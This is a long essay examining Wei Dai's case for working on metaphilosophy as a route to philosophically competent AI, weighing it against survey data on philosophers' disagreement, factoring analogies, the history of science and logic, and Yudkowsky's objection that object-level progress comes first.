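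Some philosophers doubt that the big philosophical questions will ever be answered. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes the view that these questions are permanently intractable, so that philosophers could go on improving the best realist and sceptical accounts of morality but could never choose decisively between them. Peter van Inwagen blames human intelligence. He argues that some level of ability would presumably be enough to answer these questions, and that our poor record suggests we are not far above it. It would be a coincidence if we were only just above it, so he concludes that we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that the coincidence isn't so strange, because humans do seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions. He regards the matter as open, and notes that it is itself a big metaphilosophical question.

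### Questions that left philosophy

Many philosophers would say that the comparison with science is unfair, because a question stops counting as philosophy once someone finds a reliable way to answer it. Commenters on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* made the same point in 2010. The point is true by Dai's definition of philosophy, so it can't be evidence of anything. But we can check whether the fields that split off from philosophy took over its big questions.

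The commenters tried to date when each field left philosophy. One suggested that economics left with Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in the late eighteenth century, biology perhaps not until Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace in the 1850s and 1860s, and psychology with Wilhelm Wundt's controlled experiments in the late nineteenth century. Another said mathematical logic separated in about 1930, and added that Saul Kripke gave the logic of possibility and necessity a solid basis around 1960. The first commenter thought it clear that no field had left in the thirty years before 2010. Someone else pointed out that this could be an illusion, because people tend to recognise a split only after the new field has produced a large body of work. William James's *The Principles of Psychology* still mixed experimental results with arguments about souls, decades after the first experiments.

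In most of these cases, a hard philosophical question remained unresolved. Psychologists have learned a great deal about perception and memory, but 52 per cent of philosophers in 2020 thought the mind is physical and 32 per cent thought it is not. Logicians can prove what follows from what within a formal system, yet 54 per cent of philosophers favoured classical logic and 26 per cent a non-classical one. More than 150 years after Darwin, 43.5 per cent of philosophers said natural selection acts on genes and 43.1 per cent said it acts on organisms. Physics arguably came closest to taking its big questions out of philosophy, and Chalmers thinks physics and logic both came closer than psychology or linguistics.

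He also has a more general objection. If questions leave philosophy once they are settled, that explains why the remaining questions are, as a group, unsettled, but not why the relation between mind and body is one of them and the nature of heat is not. Unless this was luck, something about the mind-body question, or about how human minds deal with it, has made it harder. A person deciding whether to spend a year on ethics needs to know whether the same is true of ethics, and they can't learn that from the history of physics.

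According to Chalmers, the cases in which empirical or formal work has produced near consensus mostly concern the concrete world or formal subjects such as mathematics, and they are much rarer in ethics and the theory of knowledge. Decision theory falls somewhere between, since its mathematics is secure but has not settled Newcomb's problem. Dai uses it as his main example of philosophical progress. People began with no concept of probability, then developed expected value and later rules for updating beliefs on evidence, and then discovered that even these rules are probably wrong or incomplete.

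In each of these departures, somebody found a way to work on one subject. Wundt brought experiments to the study of the mind, and logicians brought proof to the study of inference. None of the commenters' examples began with a theory of how to do philosophy in general. Such a theory may still be possible, but the best precedents are for modest methods, which leave most other questions untouched.

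### The record of academic metaphilosophy

Metaphilosophy has had its own journal, *Metaphilosophy*, since 1970, and between 2015 and 2017 Oxford, Cambridge and Palgrave each published a large collection on philosophical method. Much recent work concerns testing theories against intuitions, which are judgements about imagined cases like Gettier's. Conceptual analysts use such judgements to work out what a concept involves. Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to find out who shares the judgements and what influences them. Others, such as Herman Cappelen in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), deny that philosophers rely on intuitions.

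Parts of this dispute can be tested empirically, which is true of few ethical disputes. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian background judged a Gettier case differently from students of Western background. If that were right, the most famous counterexample in the theory of knowledge might reflect little more than its author's culture. Later researchers repeated the test with larger samples and mostly failed to find the difference. Philosophers on both sides could accept that result and still disagree about whether a widely shared intuition is good evidence.

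The 2020 survey included a test of this kind. Respondents considered two cases, one about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the other about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. When the questions came in one order, 89 per cent were willing to divert the trolley, compared with 78 per cent in the other order. Since the order has no bearing on what is right, this counts against trusting even professional philosophers' intuitions about such cases. But Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effect after correcting for the number of tests, so the trolley cases may be unusual.

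When the same philosophers said which methods they thought most useful or important, 71 per cent endorsed conceptual analysis and 12 per cent rejected it. Intuition-based philosophy was endorsed by 50 per cent and rejected by 29 per cent, and experimental philosophy was endorsed by 33 per cent and rejected by 36 per cent. Respondents could endorse several methods, so low endorsement of a method doesn't necessarily indicate disagreement about it, but the rejections do. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask this question in 2009, so we can't tell from these results whether opinion is converging.

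Three of the questions asked in both years give a rough idea. One was whether philosophers favour naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with natural science. Another was whether we can know anything a priori, meaning without relying on experience. The third was whether there is a real distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. The last two matter to how much a philosopher can learn by thinking alone. The next table gives the chance that two respondents picked at random chose the same answer. It covers only respondents from comparable departments who chose exactly one of the listed answers.

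| Question | If answers were evenly split | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Moral realism | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| Normative ethics | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Naturalism about philosophy | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| A priori knowledge | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| Analytic–synthetic distinction | 50% | 58% | 63% |

Philosophers agree about naturalism, the most direct question about method, about as much as they do about moral realism, and that hasn't changed. Agreement on the other two questions about method grew more than on any of the object-level questions in the table. This is the best evidence in the surveys that questions of method are more tractable, but it is weak. Those who answered both surveys moved slightly away from accepting a priori knowledge, so the overall rise in acceptance must come from changes in who answered, including younger philosophers with different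 views. W. V. Quine's attack on the analytic–synthetic distinction made the distinction unpopular for decades after 1951, and Chalmers attributes this partly to Quine's standing in the profession and his influence on graduate students. Fashion may have contributed just as much to any recovery in the distinction's popularity.

A more demanding test is whether work on method has helped with anything else. Over roughly the last century, philosophers have developed or refined formal, linguistic, empirical, phenomenological, feminist, cross-cultural and experimental methods. Chalmers thinks they have all produced insights, but that none has recently led philosophers to converge on an answer to a big question. A result from a new method usually needs a further premise to connect it to the old question, and opponents can deny that premise too. This is the most discouraging part of the record for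 anyone hoping to bypass the object-level questions. It is not decisive, because most of these methods were ways of investigating particular questions, and few of their inventors were trying to state in general what makes philosophical reasoning good.

### The argument from neglect

Dai argued in 2010 that few people had thought seriously about metaphilosophy, so there might be easy discoveries left to make. This case for metaphilosophy doesn't depend on its past results. He returned to the argument in an exchange on LessWrong in late 2025, after warning AI alignment researchers not to "roll your own metaethics", an adaptation of a rule in cryptography. Under that rule, people can invent new ciphers but should not rely on one until experts have reviewed it at length and agreed that it is secure. Likewise, researchers could have new ideas about metaethics but should not build an important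 system on them.

When a reader asked what to do instead, one of Dai's suggestions was to try to solve metaphilosophy. A commenter asked why rolling your own metaphilosophy should be acceptable if rolling your own metaethics is not. Dai answered that he was hoping for a breakthrough that everyone could accept after extensive review, so the rule against rolling your own applied to both. The commenter replied that this still gave no reason to prefer metaphilosophy, since someone could equally hope for a metaethical theory that everyone accepts. Dai responded that people have put far more effort into metaethics, so they are less likely to have missed an easy idea that would win general agreement. He did not think such a breakthrough very likely in metaphilosophy either, and recommended the attempt only to people who might be unusually suited to it.

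The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and a simple model shows what it requires. Suppose a problem either has a findable solution or doesn't, and that before anyone starts, the chance that it does is *p*. If it does, each unit of effort has a chance *r* of finding it. After *n* units have failed, the chance that there is still something to find is

*p*(1 − *r*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *r*)^*n* + 1 − *p*]

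Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is one half and *r* one tenth for both subjects, and that metaphilosophy has had 5 units of effort and metaethics 40. The chance that a solution remains to be found is then 37 per cent for metaphilosophy and 1.5 per cent for metaethics, so the next unit of effort is about 25 times as likely to succeed in metaphilosophy. Metaphilosophy would keep the advantage unless its *p* were below about 2.4 per cent. The advantage disappears, however, if metaphilosophy has also had 40 units of effort.

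Some critics in effect dispute *p*. They think few people work on metaphilosophy because the work leads nowhere. In a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Connor Leahy said that he, like Dai, had moved to ever more general questions, but had turned back after deciding that most of the more general ones were abstract, confusing nonsense. He thought metaphilosophy was so broad that thinking hard about any problem leads to it, and said it can occupy clever young people until their funding runs out if the work has no regular contact with reality. Dai's experience gives this some support, since he reported thirteen years after his first essay that he was not making much progress by himself.

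But people also stay away for reasons unrelated to how much the work produces. Leahy himself mentioned urgent practical work, the lack of institutions and funding, and the harm to one's reputation from pushing a strange idea. Dai described the positions of four unnamed acquaintances. One expected the first advanced AI to produce digital copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. The third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working on other parts of AI safety, and the fourth thought it too neglected but was better suited to something else. Dai does not say that any of them worked hard on the problem and gave up. Four people are a tiny sample, and their reasons are weak evidence about how difficult the subject is.

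Other critics dispute *n*. In another LessWrong discussion of Dai's work, a commenter objected that Plato, Kant, Hegel, Derrida and the pragmatists were all doing metaphilosophy, and that the most influential philosophers owed part of their influence to it. The history supports this. Descartes published a *Discourse on the Method* in 1637. In his preface to the 1787 edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant asked why metaphysics had not found the secure path of a science, as mathematics and physics had. In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists proposed that a statement has no factual meaning if it is neither true by definition nor open to empirical test. This principle would have disposed of much of traditional philosophy at once, but critics soon asked how it could pass its own test. Each was an attempt by very able people at roughly what Dai has in mind, and none won lasting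 agreement.

A defender of Dai could reply that most of this effort came too early to count fully. Kant had no theory of computation and only the beginnings of a theory of probability, so Dai's hope for an account as explicit as Solomonoff induction would have made no sense to him. That is a fair point about Kant, but it is less convincing about the philosophers of the last sixty years, who had those tools and a journal devoted to the subject.

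Some of this disagreement could be settled by counting how many papers in *Metaphilosophy* and the recent collections explicitly try to explain what makes philosophical reasoning good in general, rather than defending or attacking one method. If very few do, Dai is right about neglect in the sense that matters to him, however many papers there are in total. Interviews with people who tried the general problem and left would show whether they stopped because they lacked ideas or funding. If Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers their question about methods again, the answers would show whether philosophers are moving towards agreement faster on method than on ethics.

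The most direct test would be to pay a small group to work on metaphilosophy for several years, then see whether people who disagree about Newcomb's problem or moral realism all accept the result. Success would settle the matter in Dai's favour, but failure would be harder to interpret. With the invented numbers above, five more units of fruitless effort would only lower the chance that there is something to find from 37 to 26 per cent, and metaphilosophy would still look much more promising than metaethics.

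## Arguments that the general problem is the easier one

If metaphilosophy is promising only because few people have tried it, that advantage will shrink as more people try. Dai has also given three reasons to think it is easier in itself: an analogy with arithmetic, a reading of the history of science and logic, and an argument about which kinds of mistake tend to correct themselves.

### The factoring analogy

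To factor a number is to find smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. In 2019 a commenter asked Dai whether any solution to decision theory at the general level wouldn't also be a solution to decision theory itself. Dai agreed, but thought people could get there more easily by working on the general level. If you need to factor a large number, he said, it is much easier to look for an algorithm than to try to factor the number yourself. The argument goes:

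1. Finding an algorithm that factors large numbers is easier than factoring a large number without one.
2. Metaphilosophy is to an unsettled philosophical question what a factoring algorithm is to a large number.
3. So solving metaphilosophy is easier than settling the question without it.

A small case shows how an algorithm helps. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. The plain way is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, which works at the twenty-third prime, 83. Pierre de Fermat had a different method. He took the squares just above the number and subtracted the number from each, until what was left was also a square. For 8051 the first attempt succeeds, because 90² − 8051 = 49 = 7². Therefore

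8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Fermat's method is fast only when the two factors are close together. For 2041, the first square to try is 46², which leaves 75, and 75 is not a square. The method succeeds only on the fortieth attempt, when 85² − 2041 = 72² gives the factors 13 and 157. Dividing 2041 by each prime in turn finds 13 on the sixth try.

In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a way round this. To factor 2041 with his method, we subtract it from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51, which gives 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400². The product of 46, 47, 49 and 51 is 5,402,838, so 5,402,838² − 50,400² is a multiple of 2041. Euclid's algorithm then quickly finds that 2041 and 5,402,838 − 50,400 share the factor 13. Most modern factoring algorithms build on Kraitchik's idea. In 1970 people could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers,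 and by 1990 the record was 116 digits.

Pomerance observes that people don't need to prove that such a method works in general, because anyone can easily check a proposed factor. The check takes one multiplication, whatever the size of the number and however the factor was found. An inventor can therefore guess an algorithm, try it on small numbers, see it fail on 2041 and repair it. This is a large part of why the first premise is true.

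To test a philosophical method, philosophers would need questions whose answers people already know. If they used the few questions on which nearly everyone agrees, a method could pass by reproducing common opinion, which was wrong about knowledge until Gettier. A better test might be to give a method only what philosophers had written about knowledge before 1963 and see whether it came up with Gettier's counterexamples. This would test whether the method can find an objection that people recognise as good once they see it, which is part of philosophical skill. It would not test the method on questions where people disagree about the force of an objection.

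Some questions, such as how to bet on dice, have an outside check. That check makes them good tests of a method, but the question of whether insects matter lacks one, so we learn little about how a method will do on insects from its success on dice. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because 8051 and a 129-digit number differ only in size, and multiplication checks the factors of both. A defender of Dai could answer that people who really understood why a method worked would not need to test it. That may be so, but the analogy would then have to be with proving an algorithm correct before anyone had run it, and Pomerance's account gives no reason to think this is the easy way to factor a number.

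The first premise also depends on how many numbers someone has to factor. Pomerance was sure he could divide by everything up to 90 in the five minutes, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. If a method takes *F* hours to find and saves *s* hours on each of *k* questions, it is worth finding only when *ks* is greater than *F*. Nobody knows what *F* is for philosophy. The analogy is strongest for an AI that will meet a great many questions, some of them unforeseen, because *k* is then large. For a builder who needs one answer soon, *k* is close to 1.

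Other analogies suggest that the general problem is harder. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* noted that walking is easier than programming a robot to walk, and adding numbers is easier than specifying an algorithm for addition. Dai replied that humans can already do philosophy, only very slowly, so these comparisons are not much evidence of how hard metaphilosophy is. That seems right, but the factoring comparison has the same limitation. It describes how the general problem could be easier but gives little evidence that philosophy is like that.

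### The precedent of science and logic

Dai's historical argument is in the same essay. According to him, people in the past used philosophy to find faster methods:

1. Philosophical reasoning is too slow to be a good way of settling questions one at a time.
2. People have done better by using it to find methods for whole classes of question, and so produced the scientific method, logic and decision theory.
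3. Unsettled philosophical questions are another such class.
4. So people will do better by using philosophy to find a method for philosophy.

The second premise suggests that philosophers supplied methods which others then used. Whether they did depends on the order of events.

Most of what we now call the philosophy of science came after Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation in 1687. Some came earlier, since Francis Bacon had called for systematic observation and experiment in 1620, and Newton included rules of reasoning in his own book. But Galileo was already timing balls as they rolled down slopes before Bacon's book appeared. David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past, and in 1934 Karl Popper described science as a series of attempts to refute theories. Philosophers still disagree about Hume's question, but physics has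 advanced without an answer to it.

In logic the gap is much longer. Aristotle had a theory of valid argument before Euclid wrote his geometry, but it was too weak to express most of Euclid's proofs. Gottlob Frege published the first logic that could express them in 1879, after mathematicians had been proving theorems for more than two thousand years and using calculus for two hundred. Frege later tried to derive arithmetic from a more ambitious system, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Mathematicians kept arithmetic because they trusted it more than Frege's account of it. Yet the new logic soon led to results that nobody could have reached without it, including Turing's proof about the halting problem.

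Decision theory also began with particular cases, and the history Dai sketched in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* starts with gambles. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes when two players abandon a game. Suppose the first to win three fair rounds takes everything, and they stop at two rounds to one. The leader has a half chance of winning the game in the next round and, if that round is lost, a half chance of winning it in the one after. The leader should therefore get ½ + ½ × ½, or three quarters of the stakes, rather than the two thirds that dividing by rounds won would give. Anyone can check this by playing many games from that score. General theories of rational choice under uncertainty came in the twentieth century.

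In all three cases most of the method came after success on particular questions, but it was still useful, as factoring clearly shows. Kraitchik's idea was about fifty years old when Richard Schroeppel worked out, in the late 1970s, roughly how many steps methods of that kind should take. His analysis showed that they wasted time recognising which of the leftover numbers have only small prime factors. Schroeppel used it to design a better algorithm, and in 1981 Pomerance found a still faster way of doing this step. By 1990 Pomerance's algorithm had doubled the length of the numbers people could factor.

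So the history supports a more modest version of Dai's second premise, that once people are good at something, a theory of how they do it can make them much better. Whether philosophers are good enough at philosophy yet is a separate dispute. Dai thinks humans have made real progress in philosophy, and if he is right, the fact that skill came before theory in the past does not count against him.

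One commenter disputed that philosophers deserve the credit for methods. The commenter argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating a manageable piece of a large question for some science to work on, but only occasionally contribute an outline of a method, as Popper did. The early history of probability fits this view fairly well, since Pascal and Fermat solved a gambling problem by doing mathematics. If the commenter is right, people who want more progress should try to break metaethics and decision theory into pieces that other fields can handle, without waiting for a general theory of philosophy.

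### The basin of attraction

Dai's remaining argument does not require philosophy to resemble arithmetic or physics. Its central idea is a basin of attraction, the set of flawed starting points from which a process of self-correction still reaches the right end point. Dai offered it in 2019 as a guess:

1. However long people search, they cannot be sure that an AI's decision theory or its metaphilosophy is free of mistakes.
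2. An AI with a somewhat mistaken decision theory may keep the mistake for ever.
3. An AI with a somewhat mistaken metaphilosophy can use it to find mistakes, including mistakes in the metaphilosophy itself, so it has a wider basin.
4. Humans plausibly have a metaphilosophy that is already inside the basin, though their decision theory clearly is not.
5. So builders can get away with more mistakes in metaphilosophy than in decision theory.

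This would make metaphilosophy easier in the sense that a builder could stop sooner. It is the most important of Dai's arguments for anyone with a deadline, because the builder would only have to get close enough instead of attempting the hopeless task of getting everything right.

His 2010 essay contains an example of an agent outside the basin. The agent predicts by Solomonoff induction and always chooses the act with the best expected result. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, gives zero to anything uncomputable, such as the aliens' boxes. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, whereas a hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches about 51 per cent after twenty observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. The agent would attribute each correct answer from the box to some program that happens to print the right answers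 so far. It would also refuse a better prior if someone offered it one, because it would judge the offer by the prior it has.

Commenters asked in what sense this agent is wrong. One imagined it betting on a sequence of numbers that no program can compute, and suggested that if it loses money, perhaps making money isn't its goal. Another replied that if it loses because it expects the wrong numbers, it has a false belief whatever its goals are. Someone else asked whether Dai had any reason besides intuition to trust human judgement about the boxes over the agent's. He may not have one, since the universe might be computable. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the agent could not find out if it were wrong.

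Some flawed decision theories are less rigid than this. A causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's predictor next year has a reason to become a one-boxer now, but loses that reason once the predictor has made its forecast. By a one-boxer's standards, the causal theorist corrects only part of the mistake. Two-boxers see no mistake, so even saying that causal decision theory lies outside the basin means taking a side in an object-level dispute.

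The fourth premise rests on the human record. For example, people noticed problems with their theory of rational choice that an agent built to follow it could not have noticed. People may be using their current idea of bad reasoning to look for bad reasoning, and that idea may be good enough for them to remove mistakes faster than they add them. Dai said in 2010 that he did not know why humans can do this. He considered that nearly all minds might be able to, that evolution might have produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or that humans were lucky. The width of the basin depends on which explanation is right. If humans were lucky, a machine that reasons slightly differently could easily miss the basin.

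Several commenters thought that evolution had selected people for winning arguments and resisting manipulation. An ability that evolved this way would help people notice flaws in what others say, but it might also lead them towards whatever is most persuasive, whether or not it is true.

### Where self-correction might end

An old method for finding square roots shows what can go wrong. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess *x*, replaces it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*, and repeats. A guess of 10 becomes 5.1, then 2.75, 1.74 and 1.44, and soon settles at about 1.41421. Any positive guess leads to the same number, but a guess of −10 settles at −1.41421, whose square is also 2. That answer is useless if the question was about the side length of a square with an area of 2. Nothing in the method reveals the problem, because the number passes the method's own test and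 further rounds do not change it.

A way of doing philosophy could go wrong like this if it was mistaken about what counts as a mistake. People who treat doubt as a moral weakness, for example, can reflect for a long time and become more consistent without ever taking an objection seriously. The basin may therefore be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A person who is bad at probability but likes hearing objections will probably improve, while a brilliant person who prefers flattering advisers may not.

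Dai's own later writing gives this worry more weight. In 2019 he used the human record as evidence that the basin was wide enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay, he argued that humans are not ready to build extremely powerful technologies until they have spent a long time fixing their own flaws. These include being bad at philosophy, not realising it, and being easily led astray by plausible philosophical arguments, for which he cites Objectivism and dialectical materialism. His main hope is still that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" over a very long time, but he now thinks the process might well fail, because early on humanity could get stuck in a basin that ends in the wrong place or stop too soon out of overconfidence.

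One commenter on the essay argued that better conduct may show only that technology has changed the incentives, since people in rich countries no longer need slaves and public figures now have millions of people watching how they behave. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. Changed incentives explain some moral change quite well, but they don't explain why anyone noticed the flaws in the theory of rational choice, so the objection weakens Dai's argument more in ethics than in decision theory.

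Others doubted that there is a single end point. One commenter observed that anyone who tries to solve ethics by learning many facts must learn them in some order, and that what they learn first affects how they interpret the rest. Slightly different versions of the same process could therefore end in strong disagreement. A commenter on the 2010 essay had suggested something similar about philosophy as a whole. If philosophy consists of finding simple approximations to how one makes decisions, creatures who make decisions differently could be equally good at philosophy and still reach different conclusions.

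The commenter who worried about the order of learning also used factoring to argue that even the best process a person can think of may miss something crucial. Someone works for a hundred years to factor an enormous number, finds only the factors 2 and 7, and concludes that what remains is prime. A stranger then names another factor, and one division confirms it. Next, the stranger hypnotises the person into believing that the number is 2 × 2, and a good process would have to distinguish this kind of help from the first. Another participant objected that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, whereas on some views of ethics a person's real values are whatever they would end up with after reflecting in a way they endorse. On those views, a process the person endorses may have no wrong end point, but different people could not expect to reach the same one.

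The best reply to these objections came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed a "Long Reflection" before humanity makes irreversible choices. Ord pointed to three thousand years of progress, often made by a few scattered people in difficult circumstances. He thinks the process should succeed if people remove the traps it could get stuck in and give it enough time. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Different end points need not be a disaster either. As one commenter put it, a good process should lead people to reject slavery and stay out of cults, but it may not matter exactly how libertarian they end up.

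This is a reasonable defence of the human process, but less helpful to someone building an AI. Ord would ideally allow the process thousands of years, and he imagines it as informal, with people who have different blind spots correcting one another. If an AI ran one explicit method for doing philosophy, all its copies, perhaps a million of them, would have the same blind spots. Its builders would have to deliberately build in disagreement and decide in advance what should count as a good objection.

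Researchers could at least test how wide the basin is. An episode of Forethought's podcast discussed comparing epistemic constitutions, the rules an AI follows in forming beliefs. Researchers could give several AIs different rules about, for example, how far to trust intuitions, let each revise its own rules, and see whether the AIs grew more alike. If they drifted apart, that would be evidence against the third premise. If they converged, the result would be harder to interpret, because AIs that had learned from the same human writing might share a mistake that none of their rules could expose. Fin Moorhouse, the podcast's host, was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

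## Arguments that object-level progress must come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed Dai's priorities in August 2009, the year before Dai wrote *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. Dai had just posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong. In the comments, Dai said he had come up with the main idea in 2001 but had not pursued it far, partly because he thought, and still did, that an AI ought to be able to come up with such ideas by itself. He suggested that finding out how people solve these problems was perhaps more important than finding the right decision algorithm, since an AI might otherwise be stuck with its makers' mistakes.

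Yudkowsky replied that Dai had nevertheless found a decision algorithm long before he found an algorithm for finding decision algorithms. He did not think this was a coincidence, because "the latter problem is much harder."

### What Dai had found

Dai proposed looking at a decision from the position of an AI's program, whose input is everything the AI remembers and perceives. For each possible output, the program evaluates everything that would follow if it returned that output for that input, not only what the act would cause. Any copy of the program would return the same output, and an accurate predictor would have forecast it. The program then picks the output with the best expected result. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on what the program returns.

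His first example was a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which he credited to another forum member, Vladimir Nesov. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Dai's program pays when asked, although paying looks like a pure loss once the coin has landed heads. It does so because a program that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way.

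Yudkowsky, who had been working on a very similar theory, congratulated him. A few days later Yudkowsky summarised his own version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which centrally advises people to choose as though they control the output of the abstract computation they are carrying out. Neither man had an explicit method for discovering such ideas, yet they arrived at much the same theory. This suggests that people can use a method they cannot state, although the two were not fully independent, since they had been discussing these puzzles on the same forum.

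Dai did not accept that he had found a decision algorithm, because his proposal had "huge gaps". It needed probabilities for mathematical facts, such as what a certain program will print, and he had assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply them. He did not know whether maximising expected value makes sense for this kind of uncertainty, or how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. Academic philosophers have not been persuaded either. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee for a philosophy journal explains why he thinks a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is wrong. He had recommended major revisions to their paper, and the editors rejected it.

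So Yudkowsky was comparing a partial answer to one question with a complete general method. It would be fairer to compare that answer with partial methods, some of which philosophers already had, such as the Dutch book test for inconsistent beliefs.

### Why answers might always appear first

Yudkowsky expected this order because he thought a little insight into method produces answers well before the method is complete. He suspected that even an informal grasp of parts of the general method would have made timeless decision theory very easy to find, because a person could run those parts in their own head. He concluded that it is very hard for work on method to get ahead of object-level work, though people can easily imagine that theirs has.

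This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people should work on object-level questions first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question takes 40 years to answer unaided and a full theory of method takes 100 years. The first tenth of the theory takes 10 years and reduces the work on the question to 2 years, so starting with method gives an answer in year 12 instead of year 40. Either way, the answer comes decades before the full theory, so the order of the results doesn't show which starting point was better. If Yudkowsky is right that a small insight helps so much, that is a reason to look for one.

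His argument is more damaging to white-box AI, whose builders need nearly the full theory. In the example, they would have to wait until year 100, and by then people would have answered the question another way.

Yudkowsky advised extreme scepticism towards anyone who claims to have a general method but still seems confused about particular problems. His example was metaethics, which he called "a solved problem". He asked how likely it was that someone who still found metaethics deeply mysterious could write an AI that would work out the correct answer. He had tried this himself and later judged that it had not worked.

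Dai asked Yudkowsky what he meant by "solved", and Yudkowsky pointed to a series of his own posts. According to Dai's later summary, Yudkowsky's view was that "morality" refers to a huge computation particular to human minds. Dai thought this didn't explain why decision theory, which is also about what one ought to do, seems to depend so much less on human peculiarities. He later listed the belief that metaethics is solved among Yudkowsky's harmful and lasting influences on AI safety. He also observed that the people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction all missed problems that others found later.

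Yudkowsky's lesson is sensible, but people can apply it only if they agree about who is confused. Yudkowsky could see Dai's continued puzzlement about metaethics as a sign that Dai was not ready to work on method, while Dai could see Yudkowsky's confidence as a sign that Yudkowsky had stopped too soon.

### Doing something and specifying how to do it

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compared Dai's plan to that of a person who can't understand mathematics and proposes to work on metamathematics instead, and asked why the higher level would be simpler. The comparison is fair about the skill required, since the people who proved the great theorems about mathematics as a whole were very good mathematicians. But they did not first have to settle the major open questions within mathematics. When Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every mathematical statement, the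 Riemann hypothesis had been open for 77 years. Metaphilosophers may likewise need to be good at philosophy but not need to have answered many of its questions.

Another commenter argued that to believe running some computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we would already have to know a great deal about that problem, or about a more general class of problems that includes it. Suppose a program meant to determine whether insects can suffer prints "yes". Unless we know something about what makes a creature able to suffer, or about what makes reasoning on such questions reliable, we have no reason to believe that answer. The commenter was therefore pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy before people had solved a good number of problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology.

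Dai answered that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, we might barely understand a complex decision but could hand it to an AI we had programmed with a good decision theory. The commenter had already allowed for knowledge of a general class, so the remaining disagreement is about how people acquire it. Dai's example gives him little support on this point, because philosophers lack a good decision theory, and the part they have began with gambles simple enough to work out one at a time.

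Chess is a better example for Dai's view. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, a participant told him that finding the source of a skill is conceptually harder than copying its results, but much quicker. Human players took centuries to build their skill at chess, whereas the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, wrote a search through possible moves. Another participant objected that Deep Blue also relied on a lot of advice from grandmasters, including opening moves and ways of scoring a position. That participant believed that knowledge advances when people conclusively solve small problems.

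The objection was right about Deep Blue, but later programs needed much less help. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, improved by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing chess programs. A general method can therefore do better than centuries of accumulated answers. But every game of chess ends in a result the program can learn from, and the builders of a philosophical AI would have no such result to train it on for most questions.

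The pessimistic commenter also pointed out that walking and adding are easier to do than to program. The commenter's third example was that people discovered electricity long before anyone understood science well enough to explain how a reasoner could have made the discovery and been confident in it. This example is the most relevant because it concerns inquiry rather than a bodily skill or a fixed procedure.

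Even if Dai is right that humans can already do philosophy slowly, the examples do suggest that stating a method is harder than using it. They do not suggest that using a method more makes it easier to state. An engineer who cannot get a robot to walk would not learn how by walking more. To show that practice helps, the commenter would need evidence that people understand a skill better as they solve more problems with it, and the history of probability provides some.

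In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that many things people find hard, such as long calculations, are easy for computers, while things a small child does without effort, such as seeing and moving, are very hard for them. Philosophy is slow and laborious for people, as calculation is, but it also relies on quick judgements about cases. Philosophers often cannot explain these judgements, which may be as hard to program as walking.

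### The path through shared methods

The same commenter saw hope for metaphilosophy in "generators", a path in which philosophers solve many problems, notice the moves their solutions share, and then justify using those moves on new problems. Dai thought their positions were close, though he gave a bit more weight to other possible paths. He did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before the first human-level AI, but saw it as a small chance of a high return.

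Dai's own decision theory shows what the early part of this path might look like. Its main move is to replace the question of what to do with the question of what a program should return, which could count as a small generator. This move gives answers to Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. For predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, it leads to the same predictions as ordinary probability theory, without a separate step for updating on each ball. Dai suggested extending it to the hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists.

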